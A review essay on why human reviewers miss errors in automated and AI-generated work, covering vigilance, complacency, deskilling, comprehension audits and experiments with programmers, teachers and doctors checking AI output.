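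To tell a loss of sensitivity from a shift in criterion, researchers need false alarms as well as misses, and people on vigilance tasks raise very few false alarms. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that this biases the usual measures of sensitivity and that the decline in vigilance may have several other causes. Fraulini (2017) disputed their argument in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*. More recent work favours a shift in criterion. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, though only for one kind of task, in which items follow one another without a break.

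In some tasks the decline may also be small. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* estimated that, over time, people had more mental lapses and became less inclined to guess that a signal was there. But the random error in their judgements shrank, and these changes partly cancelled out, so people's answers changed only modestly. Checking AI outputs is also a cognitive task, and probably a more varied one than watching a clock hand, so the decline of ten percentage points that Mackworth found may not be a good estimate of how much reviewers' performance falls over an afternoon.

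The 16 people in the engine experiment who had only the gauges to watch did well, but their sessions lasted half an hour. Because of the vigilance decrement, an employer who took away all of a reviewer's other duties might get better checking for the first half-hour and then lose some of that benefit over the rest of the workday.

### Missing things because they are rare

*Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the probability of a target may be a key influence on the decline in vigilance over time. Visual search studies have found that rarity also causes misses apart from this decline. People who seldom find a target are quicker to conclude that there is none. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen,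 as a stand-in for X-ray images of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Some of these misses may be slips of the hand, because a person who has answered "no" ninety times in a row can press the key again just before noticing the tool. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that being able to correct an answer helped much less with harder, luggage-like images. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found the effect in newly trained airport security officers, so training doesn't remove it.

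The participants in these experiments looked at every screen and answered every time, so the rare-target effect differs from the problem with the gauges, which people seldom looked at. Anna could open every statement and still miss a larger share of the errors as the system improved.

A more reliable system would still leave fewer errors undetected. If Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's figures held for statements, people checking a thousand statements with an error rate of 10% would miss 16 of the 100 errors. At an error rate of 1%, they would miss 3 of the 10. Errors would fall by a factor of ten, but missed errors would fall only by a factor of about five. There is no reason to expect the same percentages outside a search for tools, but if people do miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, anyone who assumes a fixed detection rate will overestimate the benefit of a more reliable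 system.

### How often should someone look?

Anyone with several things to watch will miss some events on any one of them, however sensibly they divide their time. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, concluded that a missed failure does not prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often an ideal observer would have looked and show that the person looked less often. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the system's design may be at fault.

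The objection applies to the 1993 figures. Each malfunction that the computer missed stayed visible for ten seconds, so someone who glances at the gauges every T seconds, where T is at least ten, catches 10/T of them. A detection rate of 33% corresponds to a glance every 30 seconds, and one of 82% to a glance about every 12 seconds. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how much each glance harms the tracking and fuel management, and on how bad a missed malfunction is. The instructions didn't specify how to weigh these harms, and they told people to focus on the other tasks. A participant could reasonably have decided that the experimenters wanted a glance every 30 seconds.

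Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned penalties to the ways people can divide their attention in a simulation of this kind, and worked out which way had the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Some simple arithmetic, much cruder than their model, shows how a less reliable system can need no more checking than a better one, even though people would ordinarily expect it to. If the automation misses two malfunctions in ten minutes, and each is visible for ten seconds, there is something to find during 20 of the 600 seconds, so a glance has a 1 in 30 chance of finding it. If it misses seven, the chance is about 1 in 9. Glances ten seconds apart never catch the same malfunction twice, so each has the same chance of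 finding something new, and more frequent glances find nothing extra. If a 1 in 30 chance is enough to justify a glance, the best interval is ten seconds at both levels of reliability. Reliability changes the answer only when it is so high that even one glance isn't worthwhile, and then it is best not to look at all.

When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently. These people therefore fell short of a defensible standard, which is what Moray and Inagaki had asked researchers to show. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson regard as inconsistent with complacency, because complacency should get worse as trust builds. Similarly, in the original experiment, the constant-reliability group started low and did not decline. The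 evidence that people checked too little is therefore stronger than the evidence that a growing record of success caused them to check too little.

These participants checked too little, so they were complacent by the definition used since the first section, whether or not their trust was growing. That definition already includes Moray and Inagaki's point, so a low detection rate alone is not enough to identify complacency.

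### A scientific concept or a folk model?

Dekker and Hollnagel objected more broadly. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they used complacency as their main example of a concept that sounds scientific but explains nothing. They argued that such a concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things researchers can measure, that it can't be falsified, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

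Aerossurance reports that when Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers back to 2005, it found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more than any other factor. In a 2015 near miss close to Doncaster, a team walked back along the line without having trains stopped. They had done the same without incident earlier that day, and after the near miss they all agreed that complacency had played a part. The word adds little here, because if investigators infer complacency from a skipped precaution, they can't also use it to explain why people skipped the precaution. The earlier uneventful walk is more informative, and it can be described without the label. Gemma Innes-Jones, a human factors consultant cited in the article, proposed asking whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it.

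In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the critics by defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust as measurable, falsifiable concepts that help predict how people perform with machines. They did not include complacency, so their reply supports that concept only indirectly, through trust.

The best defence of complacency as a concept is that experiments have tested it in falsifiable ways. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that people would watch variable automation better than constant automation, and the result could have gone the other way. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that a computer aid would make students miss more, but reported a different result. Dekker and Hollnagel's first charge is harder to dismiss, because the 1976 manual defined complacency as a state of mind, while the engine experiment measured key presses. Nobody showed that the participants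 felt satisfied with themselves. It is safer to use the word for the behaviour, too little checking, and leave open what the person felt.

### When to expect it in reviewers

In the gauge experiments, anyone who looked could see that a pointer had moved, so looking was nearly the same as detecting. Reviewers of AI outputs can look and still miss the error, like the programmers who never thought of testing a refund. They may also have lost some of their ability to judge work that they no longer do themselves. A low detection rate among reviewers therefore has more possible causes than it had in the flight simulation, and experiments need to distinguish between them.

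The firmest prediction is that people miss more errors when they have other work to do at the same time. To test this, two groups of caseworkers could check the same queue of AI-drafted letters, with the same planted errors, while one group also answers the phone. If complacency comes from attention going elsewhere, the group answering the phone will catch fewer errors and leave contracts and records unopened, which can be checked in the interaction logs. If both groups miss equally many errors, it's more likely that they can't recognise them, and quieter working conditions won't help.

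Reviewers are also likely to check less when a system's reliability is steady than when it varies, even if the total number of errors is the same. An experimenter could test this by planting 40 errors over eight hours for each of two groups, spreading them evenly for one and alternating bad hours with good ones for the other. The 1993 result implies that the second group will catch more errors overall. This prediction is less certain for AI outputs than for gauges because it depends on reviewers noticing that the system has got worse, which they may not do if the defects are silent.

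To test whether a good record makes people less watchful, a study has to plant errors in the first hour and again after some weeks. A gradual fall in the detection rate would support the usual account of Anna. If the rate is low from the first day, as it was for the gauges, handing over the task is what matters, and warning reviewers not to relax over time would miss a problem that starts at the handover. Fatigue within a single shift could produce a similar fall, so the errors should come both early and late in the day. Some should be visible at a glance and others should require a comparison, because fatigue should reduce detection only of the second kind.

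A separate comparison should test the effect of rarity, with errors in, say, one output in five for some reviewers and one in a hundred for others. The logs matter more than the totals here because they show whether reviewers opened the outputs. If reviewers in the second group stop opening them, they are behaving like the people with the gauges. If they open every output but still approve a larger share of the bad ones, their behavior matches the pattern from the luggage searches. If they also wrongly reject a smaller share of the good ones, that would suggest that their criterion had shifted.

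These comparisons can show that someone checked too little only if the experiment sets a price on checks and on escaped errors. If a check costs ten cents and finds half of the errors, and an escaped error costs five dollars, checking saves money whenever more than 4% of the outputs are wrong. A reviewer who knowingly skips most of the checks is therefore saving money if 1% of the outputs are wrong, but is complacent if 10% are.

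## Losing track of work one did not do

Carla, the treasurer, suspected an error but couldn't find it because she couldn't reconstruct a balance that the system had worked out for her. She was already attentive, so a larger penalty for missed errors would do little to help her.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this kind of failure in industrial process plants run by computers. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who usually has to watch the computer and take over when it fails. Both jobs require knowledge that operators used to pick up by running the plant themselves.

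Some of that knowledge is short-lived. Operators keep in mind what the plant is doing, the predictions they have made and the actions they plan to take. Bainbridge calls this *working storage*, and it takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer must act without working storage.

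Other knowledge lasts longer but fades if people don't use it. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and will then have trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy control. Similarly, if Carla's balance differs from the system's, she can't be sure which balance is wrong.

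Bainbridge also argued that people can't check a computer in real time if it decides faster than they do and takes more into account. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. This is less of a problem for a developer reviewing a pull request, who doesn't have to check the code in real time. Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply equally to developers and plant operators, but she supported them with other people's studies and industry examples, not an experiment of her own.

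### Knowing the facts but not what they mean

To test whether automation makes people lose track of events, researchers needed a way to measure how well someone follows them. The engineer Mica Endsley proposed *situation awareness*, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and predicting what will happen next.

For the developer whose agent changed six files to add discount codes to a web shop, perception is noticing that the agent moved the line that calculates sales tax. Comprehension is realising that the shop now charges tax on the full price instead of the discounted one. Projection is foreseeing that customers who use a code will pay too much tax and ask for refunds. Review software helps with perception by highlighting every changed line. But it highlights a renamed variable the same way as a line that alters what customers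 pay, so the developer still has to work out what each change means.

A slide presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, gives an aviation example. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg, possibly because the crew had entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The digits are nearly the same, so a pilot could read them and still misunderstand what the aircraft was about to do.

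Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the effect of automation with a car navigation task. Participants either chose a route alone or had help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The system worked at one of four levels of automation. It could suggest a route and leave the choice to the person, act on its own choice if the person agreed, act unless the person objected, or decide without the person. Later the system failed, and participants had to choose without it. The researchers measured situation awareness with questions about the task and recorded how long people took to decide after the failure.

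People who used automation knew the basic facts about as well as people who had chosen by themselves, but they understood less of what the information meant for their decision. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. The slowdown appeared under full automation, and people who had kept some part in the decision recovered better.

Inattention doesn't explain this result well. Unlike the people who missed the gauge failures, these participants had no joystick or fuel pumps to distract them, and they could report the information, so they had evidently looked at it. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who is shown the chosen route can take in the same facts without comparing the two routes, as they would have to if they were choosing. This explanation is plausible, but the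 experiment didn't isolate it from other differences between the conditions.

The harm Endsley and Kiris measured was a delay, which matters more to a pilot than to a reviewer who has time to spare. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, tested more ways of dividing the work between person and computer, with 30 people on a simulated control task. The results were less clear-cut. People recovered worse from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves, but situation awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options.

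### Better when it works, worse when it fails

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two *degrees of automation*. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given stage of the work or took over later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so they ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by performance, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance rose with every increase in automation, and −1 would mean that it fell with every increase.

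While the automation worked, people with more of it performed better (0.51, from 16 experiments). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been given more automation did worse (−0.34, from nine experiments). The researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The figures measure how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much, so we can't use them to estimate how many more errors a reviewer would miss.

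The evidence is weaker that people with more automation do worse because they understand less. Situation awareness fell on average (−0.29), but only five of the 11 experiments that measured it found a fall. Four found no effect and two found a rise. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts.

The trade-off was steeper in six experiments where the more automated system chose an action and the less automated one only supplied information. The correlations were 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Because of this trade-off, the researchers recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. By this account, approval prompts and pull requests are both risky,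 since the agent has already decided what to do.

### The nuclear operators who kept up

Licensed nuclear power plant operators did not show the same pattern. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had operating crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, with different degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Crews had higher situation awareness when they had more automation. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on how well they handled failures, and the expected drop in workload didn't appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

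Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom worked on the 2014 analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They object first that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the tool disappears or gives bad advice. In the simulator, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. A working tool for managing faults could well make people better at managing them.

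Wickens and colleagues also dispute the measure of situation awareness, which had operators judge how important various readings were at a given moment. Operators could partly do this from general knowledge of the plant, for example by knowing that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment had eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference in how they handled failures, and it did not measure routine performance. Operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed these reports too quickly.

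The first objection matters most for reviewers, whose job is to catch the AI system's own mistakes. A developer with an agent's summary of how the web shop takes payments may find a fault at the bank's end sooner than one without it, as the crews might with a stuck valve. But the developer may still miss an error in the summary itself.

But the objection doesn't show that the trade-off exists in control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in a response to Kaber. They doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. If they are right, we can learn little about reviewers of AI-written code from the 18 experiments, or from the nuclear simulator, which is a different complex system from code review.

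### Losing the thread and losing the skill

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* divides what it calls out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity into a loss of situation awareness and a loss of manual skill. The first is short-term and happens when a person hasn't followed a particular piece of work, while the second takes longer to develop. Time and background material can repair the short-term loss. If Carla has only lost track of the work, a quiet hour with the last three months of bank records should be enough, but if she has forgotten how the club books refunds, she needs someone to teach her again.

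Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found an example of the short-term loss in essay writing. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they had 54 people write essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, they asked each person to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. In the chatbot group, 15 of 18 people couldn't quote one correctly, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The writers had little reason to memorise anything, and a person can check a claim without being able to quote it. Still, they had written the essays minutes earlier, under their own names, and a reviewer usually has less connection than that to the output under review.

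The best-known evidence on fading skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths in the bowel during the examination. The doctors used it for some patients and not for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

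That is a large drop, and it happened in real patients. But the researchers did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Workload may have played a part, since the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Three months also seems a short time for someone who has done 2,000 procedures to lose a skill. The doctors may have kept the skill but paid less attention because they had got used to waiting for the system to point at something. The study also did not test whether they had become worse at noticing what the AI system missed.

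Some people never acquire the skill at all. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers tasks that required a Python library none of them knew, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

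Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random, so their experiment is better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. It also measured something close to most of a code reviewer's work, which is reading code and finding its faults. Its main limit is that the programmers spent only one short session with the library and took the quiz straight afterwards, and the gap might close or grow over months of real work. Among those with the assistant, the programmers who asked it for explanations as well as code tended to do better on the quiz, but they chose to work that way, so they may have been the keener learners.

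### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues combine the short-term and long-term losses into a single claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a person who supervises an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and work things out, and so gets worse at the skills that oversight requires. A better agent worsens the problem because it needs help less often, and the remaining cases are difficult.

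Their position paper relies on other people's results and has no new data. Much of the research it cites is about people doing a task with AI rather than overseeing an agent. It also cites research on experienced developers who took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is evidence that they took shortcuts, but to show that oversight had worn them down, researchers would need to know how they reviewed code before they had agents. The paper also cites reduced brain connectivity in people who write with a chatbot, but nobody has shown that this measure predicts how many errors a person will miss later.

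Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a plan that the user must keep track of as it runs. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The first answer explains why overseeing agents is hard, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it over time. They could find it hard at first and gradually find it easier.

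A more awkward objection is that reviewing is itself practice. A developer who reads ten agent-written changes a day may see more code than before, and more varied code. Bainbridge made a related point that operators of plants with frequent alarms get plenty of experience of thinking about the process in their normal work, while the most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training. If the same is true of AI, reviewers lose their skills through long stretches in which they never have to work anything out, and someone who carefully reviews a mediocre agent could keep theirs for years.

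An experiment with developers of similar ability could settle some of this. For six months, one group would review agents' code while a second kept writing code and reviewing their colleagues' code. Both groups would take the same unaided test for planted errors at the start and the end. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the first group's score should fall relative to the second's. A third group could review agents' code but write its own one day a week, which would test one of their remedies, regular practice without AI. Bainbridge had made a similar suggestion, that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift.

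The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the same argument as Mitchell and colleagues. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and who may lose their sense for when someone has deliberately left out a clause. It proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI, and says that in many cases they could not, but gives no data for this. The test is stricter than necessary for some kinds of review, since a proofreader can find the mistakes in a novel without being able to write one. It is fair for Carla, because the only way to check a balance is to work it out.

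### Asking people to explain their own code

AI companies have particular reason to worry about this, because they use AI to build the next AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves. The paper also quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

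They propose that independent auditors regularly test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. The auditors choose a contribution, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study it before they tell the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting, perhaps 90 minutes long, much like the oral defence of a thesis. Its members must explain how the work is designed, what the code does and why they made their choices. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do that.

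The team passes if, for every important aspect, at least one person can answer adequately. If it fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would be suspended from releasing anything. Individuals are not supposed to be penalized for a failed audit, because fear of punishment would encourage them to rehearse answers.

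The auditors can check a random sample instead of examining everything. If a share f of contributions would fail and the auditors pick n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work is poorly understood, 17 audits will find at least one failure 99% of the time. If the share is only 5%, reaching the same probability takes 90 audits, so the method is better at detecting a general decline than an isolated gap.

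Nobody has tried such an audit yet, and Bodkin and colleagues say their grading criteria need to be refined through real use. Their evidence that a problem exists comes from open-source AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the median regular contributor began submitting nearly three times as much code. The fall is roughly what one would expect if reviewers wrote as many comments as before, but over more lines. This suggests that reviewers paid less attention to each line, but comment counts can't show whether they understood the code.

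The main advantage of an audit is that it would measure understanding directly. It wouldn't measure whether people catch errors, since a team could explain its design perfectly and still have missed a silent defect. If a team fails, the time it then needs to understand the work might be as informative as the grade. A team that can explain everything after two days with the code had only lost track of the work, and more time for review might have been enough. If the same people still can't explain it after two weeks, the company has probably lost the skill, or hired people who never had the chance to learn it.

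## Checks that miss the error: experiments with people reviewing AI work

Dissanayake and colleagues planted the errors in their experiment themselves, so it could show whether people catch errors, which a comprehension audit cannot. The faulty refund code came from one of their six programming tasks, and their records show how close each programmer came to finding each fault.

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python as intermediate. They did two rounds of three tasks. In each task they had a coding agent write one function, and the agent's changes went straight into the file. In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task, wrong in a way the automatic checks missed in another, and wrong enough to fail the checks in the third. Participants could submit a task only after the checks passed. They could read and edit the code, run it on their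 own examples or question the agent for as long as they liked. After the first round, they saw the results for their three solutions.

### Where the silent defects got through

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. The programmers fixed 28 of the defects, or 39%.

| How far the programmer got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
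| Tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did some checking that nobody required. In 40 they checked something relevant to the task, in 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 30 they recognised the defect. They fixed 26 defects this way and two more without a targeted test.

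Of the 43 defects that people missed, only six were missed by those who relied solely on the automatic checks. Another 28, about two-thirds, were missed after a check that could not have exposed them. With the engine gauges, by contrast, people missed failures mainly because they seldom looked. The people checking for defects wore camera glasses and a heart-rate watch, though, so they probably checked more than they would have alone at a desk.

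Some of the poorly aimed checks were requests to the agent. One participant copied in the instructions and asked the agent to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. That can work, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may well repeat the misunderstanding in its tests. A third participant noticed that the supplied example didn't include the same tag in both capitals and lower case, which the requirements said the code should treat as one tag. The participant tested that case, and the code failed.

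The defects also differed in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed an error in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it merged a class ending at ten with another starting at ten. To expose this, someone had to think of testing two classes where one starts exactly when the other ends. With six defects like the refund error, the detection rate might have been nearer 75%, and with six like the class error, nearer 8%. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends on the defects chosen and shouldn't be applied to code review in general.

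More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Confidence, time and sensors

After each task, the programmers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%). In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they had fixed and 4.12 for those they had not, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have done little to help a manager tell which defects remained.

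People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. A rating of 3 may therefore be a warning if the person usually gives a 5. But people gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

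Time spent has the same problem. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on fixing and rerunning the code, which people who saw nothing wrong didn't do. Comparing the six tasks also makes time look less important. People spent 8.7 minutes on average on the class timetable, where almost everyone missed the defect, and 6.1 on the refunds, where most people fixed it. A few more minutes of generic checking on the timetable would probably have achieved little.

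People who fixed the defect also spent more of the task not typing (62% of the time, against 43% for those who didn't fix it). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they may have been reading or thinking. They may also have been waiting while the agent made repairs. Either way, judging reviewers by how much they typed would have favoured those who didn't fix the defect.

The sensors added little. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who fixed the defect moved their eyes less often and in smaller jumps. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, most of these differences disappeared, and the difference in how often their eyes settled on something reversed. The watch's heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish the tasks where people fixed the defect from those where they missed it, and mostly reflected people calming down as the session went on.

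### After a failure people could see

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, one of whom had been "snapped" out of careless acceptance when a chatbot cited an article that didn't exist. The experiment provides some evidence that seeing an AI fail makes people check more carefully. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when the agent got one task right in between.

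If a single success undoes the effect of a failure that quickly, a reviewer who has just caught a serious error will be careless again within the hour. But those 11 tasks came from only six people, who may have been weaker at finding defects. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it only suggestive.

They also compared all the silent defects before the visible failure in each round with all those after it, and found no difference (39% and 40%). This comparison can't settle much, because the tasks came in the same order in both rounds. Half of the defects counted as coming before a visible failure were in the second round, when everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

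The improvement between the rounds was larger, with people fixing 28% of silent defects in the first and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make an extra check in the second round, but they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. When they had evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. One participant, who had been sure of all three solutions, learned that one had failed and concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Everyone got this feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. Such feedback is also unusual at work, where a silent defect may go unnoticed for months or forever.

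### Accepting a wrong statement about code

Some researchers have proposed that AI systems supply *assertions*, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result, so that a developer can check the assertion instead of the whole program. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested whether programmers can tell good assertions from bad ones.

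In one experiment, 86 Python programmers each saw ten functions, with one AI-written assertion per function. Half of the assertions were wrong. One function returns the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it should return [1], but the faulty assertion checks for [1, 1], so it would reject the correct answer.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They could tell them apart to some extent, but they leaned towards acceptance. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

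The developers' only task was to judge whether each assertion was correct, and half the assertions were wrong, so this result is hard to explain by inattention to possible errors or by errors being rare. When ten more developers thought aloud while doing the task, they often compared the assertion with the function's written description, piece by piece. This method is weakest against errors that look like a faithful paraphrase, because an assertion can mention everything in the description and still get the logic wrong.

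Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. People were less accurate when the explanation didn't match the assertion than when it did. Mismatched explanations also raised people's average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. Reviewers who read the explanation instead of the code may be judging only whether the explanation sounds right.

### Changing only the name of the grader

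None of these programmers were compared with a group that believed a person had written the code, so the results can't show whether they accepted errors because an AI had made them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made that comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and the other half that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

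When the proposed mark was harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI system had. Adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.39-point average for colleagues. When the proposed mark was lenient, the averages were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for the AI, not a significant difference.

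The other numbers are at least as worrying as the 22% that has received the attention. A teacher who left the harsh mark alone would have been three points off. The average teacher was nearly 1.5 points off even when a colleague had made the mistake, and further off when the mistake was lenient. The AI label added about a third of a point to an error that teachers were already failing to correct fully. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the teachers as less likely to correct the AI's harsh mark, but the average distance from the correct mark can't show whether fewer teachers corrected it or the same number corrected it by less.

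Some of the distance probably comes from grading habits rather than a failure of oversight. Teachers may give partial credit for a wrong answer, and several said at the end of the survey that they consider illness or learning difficulties when grading. But the researchers assigned the labels at random, so these habits shouldn't produce a difference between labels.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. The evidence for this is less convincing than the main result. The researchers asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their own marks, so the teachers may have been justifying those marks. The ratings also don't fit the explanation well. The paper reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI for both harsh and lenient marks, but if the explanation were right, a harsh grader should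 have seemed more able when labelled as an AI.

Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology deferred most clearly to the AI's harsh marks, though the researchers warn that the differences between some of these groups are uncertain. Among the programmers, experience with agents showed no benefit. Neither result supports the hope that people who are comfortable with AI will be the best at reviewing its work.

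### Doctors and wrong advice

A doctor who adopts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system makes what the cockpit experiments called a commission error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

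Doctors with the unaltered recommendations named the right diagnosis as their first choice 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those with the altered ones. The 76.1% includes three cases where the advice was good. If both groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered accuracy on the altered cases to about 62%, so doctors still got most of them right.

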